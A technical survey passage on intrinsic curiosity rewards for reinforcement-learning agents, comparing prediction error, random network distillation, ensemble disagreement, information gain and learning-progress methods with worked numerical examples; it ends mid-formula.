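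Burda and colleagues encountered an unintended noisy TV when they tested a prediction-error agent on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with 24 linked rooms on its first level. To stop agents from memorising a sequence of buttons, they used a version that sometimes repeats the previous command instead of carrying out the new one. At the boundary between two rooms, the agent therefore could not predict which room it would see next, and it ended up moving back and forth between them. Its average score was 400, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a curiosity reward.

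### Measuring error only in what commands affect

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues used the example of leaves moving in a breeze, which are hard to predict and do not matter to the agent. Their solution, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, measures error in a code φ(s) instead of in pixels. The code comes from training an inverse model, as in the later dot world of Ivashkov and colleagues, so it keeps what reveals the command and can drop the leaves. A forward model then predicts the next code, and its error is the reward:

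r = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where η is a scaling factor. Unlike in the dot world, the forward model's error also decides what the agent does next.

The main test was a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, in which the agent saw small greyscale images and received a reward only when it found a vest. When the agent started 270 steps away, the same learning algorithm without curiosity never succeeded, while the curious agent learned the task quickly. From 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in two of three runs, and a version that measured prediction error in pixels never did. When the researchers replaced 40% of every image with white noise in the 270-step task, the curious agent still reached a perfect score, but the pixel version did much worse than before.

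Pathak and colleagues also trained an agent on Super Mario Bros. with no reward from the game. It crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying kept it from seeing new scenes. It could not get past a pit 38% of the way through the level, because crossing it takes a particular sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. Curiosity could not help, since the agent had never seen anything beyond the pit.

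The reward can also run out. On the game's third level, the agent trained on the first level covered an average distance of 319 without further practice. After more curiosity-driven training on the third level, it covered only 98. It had reached an obstacle it could not pass, and everything before the obstacle had become predictable. With almost no reward left, its behaviour slowly got worse.

The inverse model protects the agent only from noise that its commands do not affect. Suppose the arm can press a button that makes the screen show a new random picture. To recover the command "press", the inverse model has to detect that the picture changed, so the code keeps some information about the picture. The forward model cannot predict which picture will come next, so the noisy TV problem returns. The code may also leave out too much. Pathak and colleagues wanted it to include things that the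 agent cannot control but that can affect it, such as an approaching vehicle. Training the code to recover commands does not directly encourage it to keep them.

### Copying a random network

Burda and colleagues avoided the problem of random outcomes by giving the agent something else to predict. In *random network distillation*, a neural network f with fixed random weights turns each observation x into a list of numbers. A second network, f̂, learns from the agent's observations to produce the same list, and its error is the reward:

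r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The numbers are arbitrary, but f always gives the same output for the same input, and f̂ is flexible enough to copy it. The error is therefore high mainly where f̂ has seen few similar examples. Burda and colleagues tested this by training f̂ on images of handwritten zeros mixed with a varying number of examples of one other digit. The more examples of that digit f̂ had seen, the lower its error on new ones. The reward is thus a rough measure of how rarely the agent has seen something similar.

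In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that acts at random finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. With random network distillation and no access to the score, an agent consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms. When agents also had access to the score, the best one often found 22 rooms, and the average was 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. In 2018 this was the first result above the human average that did not use demonstrations or the game's internal state. Training took about two billion frames. The method failed to score in Pitfall! and reached only 8,666 points in Private Eye, where people average 69,571.

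Once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, it would jump back and forth over a moving skull or pass repeatedly between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggested that dangerous situations are hard to reach, so they remain rare in the agent's experience and keep earning a reward. The agent could not carry out long-term plans. The first level has four keys and six doors, and the player has to save two keys for the last two doors. The agent usually used its keys early because the reward for saving them was too small.

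The reward depends on observations, not on commands, so once the arm has looked at the closed drawer often enough, looking at it gives almost no reward, even if the arm has never pulled it. Pulling the drawer is rewarded only if it reveals something new. The agent can also still get stuck watching random pictures. The screen that shows 0 or 1 soon stops giving reward because it has only two pictures, but a screen full of white noise never repeats a picture, so every one can count as new.

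### Disagreement between models

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta trained several forward models on the same experience. Each began with different random weights and learned from its own random sample of the transitions. The reward is the spread of their predictions, or *ensemble disagreement*:

r = (1/K) × sum over k of ‖fₖ(s, m) − f̄(s, m)‖²

where K is the number of models, fₖ is the prediction of model k, and f̄ is the average prediction. They used five models.

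Suppose three models predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for how far the untried drawer will open, where 0 is stuck and 1 is fully open. The average is 0.5 and the squared differences from it are 0.09, 0 and 0.09, so the disagreement is 0.18/3 = 0.06. For the screen, all three models have learned to predict 0.5, so the disagreement is 0. If the drawer then opens fully, the two rewards compare as follows.

| Situation | Squared error of the average prediction | Disagreement |
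|---|---|---|
| Screen, after long watching | 0.25 | 0 |
| Drawer, first pull | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Drawer, after many pulls | 0 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error gets the same reward from a screen of random noise as from an untried drawer, although it can learn only from the drawer. Rewarding disagreement among several predictive models distinguishes the two, because disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty, the part that more experience would remove.

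Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta confirmed this with handwritten digits. In their test world, an image of a 0 always led to another 0, while an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. After enough examples, prediction error still gave a high reward for the 1s, but disagreement gave almost none for either digit. In a simulated maze, the two rewards worked about equally well, but disagreement worked better once the researchers added a television whose channel the agent could change.

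The formula for disagreement also does not contain s′, so the agent can calculate its reward before it moves. Instead of relying on trial and error, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta could therefore adjust the policy directly by calculating how a small change in the command would change the disagreement. They tried this on a real robot arm with a depth camera and three objects on a table. The agent chose a point on the table, one of 16 angles, and whether to push or grasp, which gives about 1.6 million possible actions. After 700 interactions, the researchers tested it on new objects. It touched an object in about 67% of its actions, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for an agent rewarded for prediction error.

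The two agents differed in training method as well as reward, since the prediction-error agent learned by trial and error, so the reward alone does not explain the gap between 67% and 1%. The designers also supplied the pushing and grasping movements and an image-processing network already trained on a large photograph collection. Someone replaced the objects by hand whenever the robot had cleared them away or finished 100 interactions.

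### Information gain and practice inside a world model

Information theory gives a more exact account of what disagreement estimates. The *information gain* of a command is the amount that its result is expected to reveal about w, the unknown rules of the world:

I = H(s′ | s, m) − H(s′ | s, m, w)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about the result, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the rules. For the random screen, both are one bit, so the gain is zero. For a drawer that is equally likely to be locked or unlocked, the first is one bit and the second is zero, so the agent gains one bit from one pull.

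*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) connected this formula to ensembles. If every model assumes the same fixed amount of randomness, the second term is constant. The first term grows as the models' predictions move apart, so choosing commands with high disagreement approximately maximises the information gain. The paper's version of disagreement divides by K − 1 instead of K, which gives 0.09 for the drawer.

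Their system, Plan2Explore, also changed how the agent uses the reward. Most earlier curious agents acted first and worked out afterwards how novel the result was, so they learned to return to places that were no longer new. Plan2Explore looks ahead instead, by repeating a cycle:

1. It trains a world model on all the transitions it has collected.
2. It trains five small models to predict the next image code from the world model's state and a command.
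3. It trains a policy inside the world model to reach states where those five models disagree.
4. It follows this policy in the real environment and adds the new transitions to its data.

The third step requires no additional real experience. A version that could plan only one step beyond its recorded states did worse, which suggests that planning further ahead helps.

Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on 20 simulated control tasks, in which the agent saw only small camera images. The agent explored without any task reward, but its world model supported zero-shot performance close to that of Dreamer, which received the task reward throughout. In one test, Dreamer had learned only to make a simulated cheetah run forward. When the task changed to running backward or flipping, its model was little better than one from random exploration, while Plan2Explore's model worked for all of these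 tasks. The experiments used three runs per condition.

Sukhija and colleagues used information gain to improve exploration when there is a task as well. They estimated it with an upper bound:

I ≤ sum over j of log(1 + σⱼ²/σ²)

where σⱼ² is the disagreement about reading j and σ² is the variance of the random noise. The drawer's disagreement of 0.06 gives log(7) ≈ 1.95 if the noise variance is 0.01, but only log(1.24) ≈ 0.22 if it is 0.25. The same disagreement is worth less when noise will obscure the answer.

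They then added the information gain to the Boltzmann rule, making the probability of a command proportional to exp(Q(s, m)/α + I(s, m)). If the two values just calculated belonged to two commands with the same Q, the agent would choose the first command 7/1.24 ≈ 5.6 times as often as the second. With a large α, an agent using the original rule chooses at random, whereas one using the new rule tends to choose informative commands. The method also balances task and curiosity automatically. Combined with several standard learning algorithms, it performed best on average in simulated control tasks, including making a humanoid stand, walk and run from camera images.

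### Where disagreement misleads

The disagreement reward for noise becomes small only after enough training. Suppose each model has seen ten independent samples from the random screen. Their estimates of each pixel's average will differ with a variance of about 0.25/10 = 0.025, which is less than the 0.06 for the drawer. But the reward adds up over all the predicted numbers, so a screen with 1,000 independent pixels would give 25. Each model would need more than 4,000 samples before the whole screen gave a smaller reward than the drawer. Predicting compressed codes instead of pixels reduces the problem but does not remove it in principle.

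Models can also agree on a wrong prediction. If all five have learned that drawers open, they may all predict that a locked drawer will open, and the agent will have no reason to try it. Models that predict only an average will also give the same prediction for a dial that always reads 0.5 and a screen that flips evenly between 0 and 1, so they cannot disagree about which one is present. Sekar and colleagues acknowledged that their method measures what the agent can learn about the average outcome.

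Even when disagreement accurately reflects uncertainty, it may lead the agent to explore something useless, such as how its arm will swing through an unfamiliar part of the air. When Iten and colleagues left touch out of the reward, their simulated gripper rarely engaged with the object, so they gave more weight to uncertainty about touch.

### Avoiding the same discovery twice

All the rewards so far compare a situation with the agent's whole past experience. The agent can collect them several times for the same discovery within one attempt, because the models usually do not update until the attempt ends. The arm could spend a whole attempt pulling one uncertain drawer and leave three others untouched.

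*Never Give Up* (2020) multiplies two kinds of novelty, one for the current episode and one for the agent's lifetime. For the first, the agent keeps a memory of codes for what it has seen and empties it at the start of every episode. It compares the current code x with each of its k nearest neighbours y in this memory:

K(x, y) = ε / (d²(x, y)/dₘ² + ε)

where d is the distance between the codes, dₘ² is a running average of such squared distances, and ε is a small constant. The value is 1 for an exact copy and close to 0 for a distant code. The reward for the episode is approximately 1 divided by the square root of the sum of these values. With ten neighbours and ε = 0.01, it is about 3.2 if all ten are at the average distance and 0.32 if all ten are exact copies.

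The method measures lifetime novelty by the error from random network distillation, according to the summary in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022). A drawer that the arm has opened in every earlier episode is new at the start of the next one but has low lifetime novelty. A drawer that the arm has just discovered has high lifetime novelty, but the episode reward falls when the arm keeps returning to it. Of the 24 rewards that Keller and colleagues compared, this combination of lifetime and episode novelty best prepared agents for image-based tasks that require combining several steps.

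Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, objected that methods like this set the balance between the two kinds of novelty by hand. Their method, *conditional information gain*, published in May 2026, derives both from one question, which is how much a step would reveal beyond what the agent already knows and what the earlier steps of the same plan would reveal. Let δₖ(t) be the difference between model k's prediction at step t and the average prediction. The overlap between two steps is

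D(i, t) = (1/K) × sum over k of δₖ(i) · δₖ(t)

When i and t are the same step, this is the ordinary disagreement. The reward for the second step of a plan is then

r₂ = log( D(2, 2) + n − D(1, 2)² / (D(1, 1) + n) )

where n is the amount of random noise, which the method estimates from the models' errors. For later steps, a matrix calculation subtracts the overlap with all the earlier steps together.

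Suppose a plan has the arm pull two drawers, and n = 0.01. For the first drawer, the three models again predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If they predict the same for the second, all the overlaps are 0.06, and the number inside the logarithm for the second pull is 0.07 − 0.0036/0.07 ≈ 0.019. The second pull adds little because the first would already show which model is right about both drawers. If the models instead predict 0.67, 0.15 and 0.67 for the second drawer, the disagreement is still 0.06, but the overlap with the first drawer is zero, so the number inside the logarithm stays at 0.07 and the second pull gets its full reward.

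Joseph and colleagues tested the method in 12 simulated settings with five runs each. Six were grid worlds in which the agent had to find keys and open doors. The others involved a four-legged robot in a maze, object manipulation and button pressing. Five of the 12 included a noisy TV that responded to the agent's commands. The agents received no task reward and planned 15 steps ahead inside a world model. All the methods used the same underlying agent, so only the curiosity reward differed.

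In one grid world, conditional information gain led to about ten times as many successes as Plan2Explore's disagreement reward. When the grid worlds contained a noisy TV, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, random network distillation and three other methods fell to almost no successes. Only the two rewards based purely on disagreement kept working, and conditional information gain did better than Plan2Explore in all three worlds. In a setting chosen at random from the 12 tested, it had an estimated probability of at least 79% of beating each other method.

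It was not the best method in every test. In one grid world without noise, a method that rewards states far from those already visited had about twice as many successes. In a setting with few possible arrangements of objects, Plan2Explore covered all of them sooner. In the button task with noise, multiplying an episode reward by disagreement worked best, and Joseph and colleagues could not explain why. The method's advantage was largest where consecutive steps tend to reveal the same thing, as when a four-legged robot is still learning to walk. In that setting, removing the correction for overlap slowed learning. On a broader set of simulated bodies, Keller and colleagues found that the method did about as well as ordinary disagreement and Never Give Up. The amount of calculation also grows with the cube of the plan's length, which could make the method too slow for plans of hundreds of steps.

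### When the best score does not mean the best exploration

These experiments don't show whether a poor result comes from the reward or from the difficulty of learning to maximise it. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett separated the two in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (October 2026) by asking what an agent would do if it maximised each reward perfectly.

Their main example is a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with it. If it inspects, it learns at once whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display then stays off. If it plays, it never gets this answer, but the display keeps showing random digits and colours according to rules the agent already knows. It can hear the alarm in either mode.

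Viteri and colleagues compared the two choices by asking whether an agent that made one could produce a convincing record of the other. By this test, inspection is the better exploration. An agent that inspected can produce a convincing record of playing by copying down the alarm and generating the digits with coin flips, because it knows the display's rules. An agent that played cannot produce a convincing record of inspecting, because after any period of silence the alarm may still ring later or may never ring, so the agent can only guess the answer that inspection would have given.

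Several well-known rewards favour playing. If the agent adds up its reward over at least 64 steps, a reward for rarely seen observations favours playing because the display keeps producing more varied observations. A reward for surprising observations also favours it, because random digits never become predictable. Empowerment does too, because the agent can influence the digits only while the display is on. Over any finite period, information gain correctly favours inspection.

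However, an agent that plays loses because Viteri and colleagues use a strict standard, which requires a reliable answer for every possible delay, however unlikely. They assumed that the alarm has an even chance of never ringing and that each longer delay is half as likely as the one before. After 20 silent checks, the chance that it will still ring is about one in a million. Judged by average uncertainty, an agent would soon give up almost nothing by playing.

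In their second example, an agent can learn four unknown bits all at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. One possible reward adds up how far the agent's probabilities move with each observation. Learning all four bits at once earns 1.875, while learning three in turn earns 1 each time, for a total of 3, so the agent earns more for learning less. Information gain instead gives 4 bits for the first choice and 3 for the second.

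Viteri and colleagues also proved a positive result for settings with finitely many possible worlds, each of which the agent initially gives some probability. If the agent adds up its information gain without discounting later rewards, any policy that collects strictly better evidence receives a strictly higher score. The finite number matters because a small average error then implies a small error in every possible world. With infinitely many worlds, as in the alarm example, the average error can be tiny even when the error is large in a world that the agent considers very unlikely.

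An ensemble fits these conditions in a narrow sense. If the agent treats its five models as the only possible worlds, maximising total information gain would lead it to the best evidence about which model is right. But the actual drawer may behave like none of them, and practical agents also discount later rewards and estimate information gain only approximately. Viteri and colleagues constructed another score that rewards every improvement in exploration, even with infinitely many worlds, but proved that no algorithm can calculate it in general. In a small computed study of 22 sets of possible worlds, a simplified version led to better evidence than a standard belief-based reward in 18 sets and worse evidence in two. They chose how to present these comparisons after seeing the results, and an earlier test had produced no wins.

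## Rewarding learning progress

A curious agent can use ensemble disagreement to find where it still has something to learn, but this requires several models. An agent with a single model can get similar information by tracking where its prediction error has been falling. *Learning progress* is the rate at which this error falls. An agent rewarded for learning progress seeks situations where its error is falling, which may not be those where its error is highest.

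Suppose the table-top arm has spent some time watching a screen of random pictures, closing its gripper on empty air, and nudging the ball.

| Activity | Average error earlier | Average error now | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the random screen | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Closing the gripper on air | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Nudging the ball | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

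An agent rewarded for prediction error will keep watching a screen of random noise, because its error there never falls. This is known as the noisy-TV problem. An agent rewarded for reducing its error will nudge a ball instead, because it can learn to predict how the ball moves. Once its predictions of the ball stop improving, the reward drops to zero and the agent turns to whatever it is then learning fastest.

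### Comparing like with like

Measuring the fall in error is harder than the table suggests. The simplest method, which Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, trace to Schmidhuber's 1991 work, compares the error on one transition just before and just after the model learns from it:

r = (error before the update) − (error after the update)

Oudeyer and colleagues saw two problems with this. First, it works only for models that learn slowly, because a model that memorises every transition always has zero error afterwards, even if the transition was pure noise. Second, a single comparison is sensitive to chance.

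Averaging the errors over time reduces the effect of chance but creates another difficulty if the agent does several things. Suppose the arm nudges the ball, with an error of 0.4, and then closes its gripper on air, with an error of 0.05. Its average error drops by 0.35, which is more than the 0.2 drop from learning about the ball. The agent would earn its largest rewards by switching from hard activities to easy ones. It therefore has to work out which situations are similar and compare its errors only with earlier errors in those situations.

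### Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity

Oudeyer and colleagues called their solution *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity*, or IAC. It divides the sensorimotor space, which contains every possible combination of sensor readings and motor commands, into regions, and tracks progress separately in each. The agent repeats these steps:

1. It stores the latest transition in the region that covers its sensor readings and command. At the start, one region covers everything.
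2. When a region has collected 250 transitions, the agent splits it in two at some value of one sensor or motor signal. It chooses the cut that makes the next sensory states within each half as alike as possible.
3. Each region has its own forward model. In the experiments, this model simply looked up the most similar stored transitions.
4. The agent adds the squared error of its latest prediction to the region's list of errors. When a region splits, both halves inherit the list.
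5. It calculates the region's learning progress by subtracting the average of the latest 26 errors from the average of the 26 errors up to 15 entries earlier.
6. It considers a set of possible commands, finds the region each would fall into, and carries out the one whose region has shown the most progress. In about 35% of cases it chooses at random instead.

The method assumes that a region's recent progress will continue for one more step, and it considers only the next reward. Oudeyer and colleagues chose this simplification so they could study the reward without the complications of a full reinforcement learning system.

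They first tested IAC on a simulated two-wheeled robot in a room with a toy. The robot set its two wheel speeds and the frequency of a sound, and had to predict its distance from the toy. In one band of frequencies, the toy moved at random. In another, it jumped to the robot, so the distance was always zero apart from sensor noise. In a third, it stood still, so the distance depended on the wheel speeds. The robot was not told that sound was different from movement, but it made its first cut along the sound frequency, at 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1.

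After 250 random steps, the robot concentrated on sounds that made the toy jump to it. Once it could predict that result, it switched to sounds that made the toy stand still, and it largely avoided those that made the toy move at random. Random choice was better at first, because a third of its sounds made the toy stand still, where the robot had most to learn, while IAC was still choosing the easier jump sounds. Over 100 repetitions, however, IAC learned to predict the stand-still sounds about 2.6 times faster than random choice. The benefit was mainly speed, since the final errors were close, at about 0.090 and 0.096 in a typical run.

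### The Playground Experiment

In the Playground Experiment, Oudeyer and colleagues put a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could bash. Five numbers controlled the robot's movements. Two turned its head, one set how deeply it crouched to bite, and two set the strength and angle of a bash with its leg. Three sensors, each giving 0 or 1, detected whether the robot saw an object, whether it had something in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. Random commands rarely affected the last two sensors, because the robot had to look in the right direction as well as bite or bash.

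Each action took about a second, and a run lasted several hours. In the run that the researchers described in detail, the robot's behaviour passed through these phases:

1. It mixed all its movements at random.
2. It only looked around.
3. It bit in all directions.
4. It bashed without looking at the toy it could bash.
5. It moved its gaze around one of the objects, so that the object went in and out of view.
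6. It bit the toy that it could bite, often successfully, and returned to this later.
7. It bashed the toy that it could bash, often successfully.

Oudeyer and colleagues repeated the experiment several times on the real robot and saw similar patterns. To measure how consistently these patterns appeared, they trained a program on several thousand recorded actions to predict how the playground would respond, then ran IAC 200 times with this program in place of the real world. The figures therefore come from simulated runs based on real data.

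In 34% of these runs, the robot went through the whole sequence. This was defined as concentrating on looking first, trying to bite anywhere before biting the right toy, and bashing anywhere before bashing the right toy, with biting and bashing in either order. Most runs met this definition if looking did not have to come first. The robot reached a period of frequent successful biting in every run and of frequent successful bashing in 78%. It usually concentrated on biting before bashing, though one example run had the opposite order and another began with successful bashing.

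The researchers attributed the order to complexity. Looking depends on two numbers, biting on three and bashing on four, so each has more combinations to learn than the last. Nobody programmed the order or rewarded a successful bite, but the designers supplied ready-made movements for biting and bashing and a sensor for the result of each. They also stuck visual tags on the toys so that the robot could detect them, and let the toys come to rest before the next action. The experiment shows that learning progress can order the practice of a few prepared skills. The robot did not have to discover the skills themselves, unlike Modayil and Kuipers's robot, which had to discover how to push a bin.

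*Discovering communication* (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2006) extended the experiment with a second AIBO that imitated the learning robot's sounds, but only when the learning robot was looking at it. The learning robot had seven motor signals, including the pitch and length of its own sounds, and five sensory signals. It first practised single kinds of movement without matching them to the right object, then bit and bashed the right toys, and finally concentrated on making sounds towards the other robot. Sounds came last because pitch and length can take any value in a range, which makes them harder to predict than a sensor that reads only 0 or 1.

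Most runs followed this general order, although Oudeyer and Kaplan gave no statistics. They presented the experiment as a way of thinking about how children might discover communication through play, not as a model of child development. The robot got no special reward for social contact, but its sounds could only make the other robot answer, so the designers had made vocal exchange the one thing left to learn.

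### Repairing the regions

Baranes and Oudeyer (2009), in *R-IAC*, found that IAC explored inefficiently in harder settings because of how it split regions and chose among them. It split them according to how the sensory results varied, regardless of where the agent was learning. If it split a uniform region in two, the agent would then explore mostly whichever half happened to show slightly more progress and neglect the other. The regions also kept shrinking, so the agent concentrated on smaller and smaller parts of the space.

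Their version, *Robust Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity* (R-IAC), made four changes. It cuts each region where the two halves differ most in learning progress. It keeps the larger region after a split and tracks progress in both the whole and the parts. In 10% of cases, it picks a region by progress and then tries the command in it with the highest expected error. And it chooses regions by chance, in proportion to their progress:

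P(region n) = (LPₙ − LPₘᵢₙ) / sum over all available regions i of (LPᵢ − LPₘᵢₙ)

where LP is learning progress and LPₘᵢₙ is the lowest value among the regions. Suppose a uniform region has split into halves with progress of 0.20 and 0.18, and the lowest value elsewhere is 0. IAC would always choose the first half, apart from its random actions. If nothing else shows progress, R-IAC would choose the first half about 53% of the time and the second about 47%.

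Baranes and Oudeyer compared R-IAC, IAC and random choice in two simulations, with 30 runs of each method. In one, a two-jointed arm carried a single-pixel camera inside a painted room. The ceiling showed random noise, the front wall had a chequered pattern that became finer from left to right, and the other surfaces were white. R-IAC avoided the ceiling and the white walls and moved from the coarse end of the pattern to the fine end. IAC avoided the noise but did not clearly focus on the pattern. R-IAC improved prediction over IAC by more than IAC improved it over random choice.

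The other simulation resembled the problem of finding one's own body. A flat robot had two arms, with a camera at the end of one and a hand at the end of the other. The camera could detect the hand, clouds drifting at random in a window, or nothing. It reported just one position, without identifying it as the hand or a cloud, so the robot could tell them apart only by whether it could predict the position from its commands. During 100,000 actions, R-IAC kept the camera close to the hand about three times as much as the other methods did. Its forward model also worked better for moving the hand to a chosen place in the camera's view, while IAC did only slightly better than random choice. Baranes and Oudeyer did not test R-IAC on a real robot.

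### What a falling error can miss

R-IAC's estimates of learning progress depend less on how the agent divides the space, but they are still noisy. It estimates progress by comparing the older and newer halves of the last 50 errors in a region. Suppose the errors for the random screen have a standard deviation of 0.3. An average of 25 such errors has a standard deviation of 0.06, and the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of about 0.085. The screen will therefore often seem to show more progress than an activity in which the error is falling by 0.05. A longer window would reduce this effect, but the agent would take longer to notice that it had stopped learning.

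An agent also cannot measure its progress on an action it has never tried. If the arm has never pulled the drawer, it has no errors for that action, and only the progress estimate for the larger region containing the action can make it seem interesting. The random actions in IAC and R-IAC can lead the agent to try new things, but they work badly when the first sign of progress requires a long sequence of correct commands. Baranes and Oudeyer also pointed out that their method could not plan a route through places where the agent learns nothing to one where it would learn a lot. Plan2Explore can avoid both problems because it plans ahead towards actions on which its models disagree.

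Maximising learning progress also causes a problem when something changes. Suppose the arm can predict the drawer with an error of 0.05, and then someone jams the drawer and the error rises to 0.4. Learning progress is now −0.35, so the agent will avoid the drawer just when it needs to learn about it again. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, recommend ignoring the sign, so that a change of 0.35 in either direction attracts the agent. This also sends an agent back to skills it has begun to forget.

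Chartouny and colleagues cite evidence that people explore more after a task changes. In an experiment by Collins and Koechlin, exploratory responses rose from 5% to 40% within three or four trials of a change, then slowly returned to 5%. Chartouny and colleagues also note that researchers use several formulas for learning progress, based on prediction error, the share of correct answers or success in reaching goals, and that none is an established standard.

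### Predicting the old model's error

Regions are impractical for camera images, because a cut at one value of one pixel rarely separates meaningful situations. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, replaced them with a second neural network. Their method, *Learning Progress Monitoring*, trains a forward model together with an *error model*, which predicts how wrong the forward model was before its latest update. The reward is

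r = g(s, m) − log(e)

where e is the current forward model's mean squared error on the new transition, and g(s, m) is the error model's estimate of the logarithm of the error that the previous version would have made. To train the error model, the agent keeps a queue of recent sensory states, commands and errors. Both networks update at fixed intervals, and the agent earns no curiosity reward until the queue is full.

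For the ball in the earlier example, the reward is log(0.4) − log(0.2) ≈ 0.69. For the screen and the empty air, it is zero on average. The logarithm makes the reward depend on the proportion by which the error falls, so a fall from 0.04 to 0.02 gives the same reward as one from 0.4 to 0.2. This could keep an agent making tiny improvements to something it already predicts well.

Hou and colleagues used the expected error because they showed that comparing errors with a single stored copy of the old forward model can give a negative reward even when the agent has learned something. Assuming independent noise with a bell-shaped distribution, they proved that the reward is zero when the information gain is zero, and that it is never smaller than a fixed fraction of the information gain. This guarantees a large reward for an agent that learns a lot, but it does not rule out a large reward for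 one that learns little.

In the handwritten-digit test that Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta used, the rewards for predictable and random transitions both fell to about zero after 150 training steps. A method that estimates the noise and subtracts it needed about 400 steps and temporarily gave the two kinds of transition different rewards.

The next test, with ten runs per method, used a simulated three-dimensional maze with three rooms and 2,176 places to visit. One version had no noise, another had a wall of flickering pixels, and in the third, a command to do nothing brought up a random photograph. Averaged over the three versions, Learning Progress Monitoring visited 1,348 places, 95 more than the next best method. It led in both noisy versions, with 1,434 and 1,340 places. Without noise, a method that rewards places far in time from those already visited reached 1,276, and the averages imply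 that Learning Progress Monitoring reached about 1,269.

A similar trade-off appeared with a simulated car on a hill, where the agent had an extra command that froze the car and replaced its sensor readings with random numbers.

| Reward | Share of states visited, no noise | Share of states visited, with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
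| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error in features learned by an inverse model | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Without noise, four of the six other methods did better than Learning Progress Monitoring. With noise, it had the highest average, but its results varied by about 15 percentage points between the five runs, so its lead over ensemble disagreement is uncertain. Learning Progress Monitoring needs only two networks, while an ensemble needs several forward models.

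Hou and colleagues also tested their agent on Montezuma's Revenge, where it began to score within 20 million steps, while agents using random network distillation needed more than 40 million. The reward faded until the agent entered a part of the game it had not seen before, then rose sharply.

### Estimating how much is left to learn

Bhaskara and Wang had a different objection to Schmidhuber's one-step reward. It measures only the latest transition, but when a network learns one thing, its predictions about others can get better or worse. They therefore began with a reward that adds up the change in error on every transition the agent has recorded. Calculating this directly would mean testing the model on its whole history after every step.

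The sum becomes much simpler over a complete run. Suppose the error on one nudge of the ball is 0.4 when the agent first makes it, and later updates reduce it to 0.3, 0.25 and finally 0.1. The individual improvements are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.15, which add up to 0.3. This is just the first error minus the last, because everything in between cancels. If later rewards count as much as early ones, the agent can therefore use

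r = (current error) − (error that will remain at the end of training)

The second term is unknown during training. Bhaskara and Wang's method, Curiosity-Critic, uses another network, the *critic*, to estimate it from the sensory state and the command. After each update of the world model, the critic learns to predict the remaining error on the latest transition. It only has to learn how hard a transition is to predict, which is often easier than predicting the transition itself. If the critic predicts that the random screen's error will stay at 0.5, watching the screen earns no reward. If it predicts that the ball's error will end at 0.05, a nudge with a current error of 0.2 earns a reward of 0.15, even if the error has not yet started to fall.

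They tested this in a grid of 30 by 30 cells, each showing a picture of 200 black or white pixels. In the left half, each cell's picture never changed. In the right half, each visit to a cell showed a new random picture. The agent moved one cell at a time, starting at the boundary on the random side, and its world model learned to predict the picture from the row and column. After 35,000 steps, the researchers measured the model's average error over the left half. The table gives averages over five runs.

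| What the agent was rewarded for | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Pictures unlike those seen before (random network distillation) | 6.84 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| One-step improvement (Schmidhuber's 1991 idea) | 2.94 |
| Nothing: random moves | 2.35 |
| Positions unlike those visited before (random network distillation) | 2.22 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| The same, with the true noise level supplied | 1.74 |

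The one-step reward did much better than raw error but worse than random moves, which supports the objection that single comparisons are too noisy. With Curiosity-Critic, the agent spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the left half, compared with 43% for random moves and 95% for the version that knew the true noise level. The critic's estimate for the random cells came within 5% of the correct value after 400 steps.

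The critic was less accurate at first for the learnable cells. It learns from the errors that remain after each update, which are large everywhere early in training. Its estimate for the left half rose for about 500 steps and then fell as the world model improved. During that time, the agent underestimated how much it could still learn there. Curiosity-Critic therefore starts with much the same information as the earlier methods, which is how far recent updates have reduced the error. It needs time to distinguish cells that are slow to learn from cells that cannot be learned.

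The test world was also very simple. The agent knew its exact position, nothing blocked its way, and random movement was already a good strategy. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested the method on images from a simulated robot or game. They left out ensemble methods because they wanted to compare rewards that need only one world model.

### Whether people follow their progress

These methods draw on the psychological idea that people prefer tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) tested whether people also respond to improvement itself. They analysed data from 382 people who played an online game with four families of monsters. On each turn, a player chose a family, saw one of its monsters, guessed which of two foods it liked, and learned whether the guess was right.

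In the easiest family, one visible feature decided the food. In the next, one feature decided it and another was irrelevant. In the hardest learnable family, the food depended on a combination of two features, and in the fourth the answers were random. Everyone practised each family 15 times and then made 250 free choices. The researchers told about half the players to learn as much as they could about all the families and to expect a test. The others could choose as they liked.

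Ten and colleagues modelled the attractiveness of each family as

U = w₁ × PC + w₂ × LP

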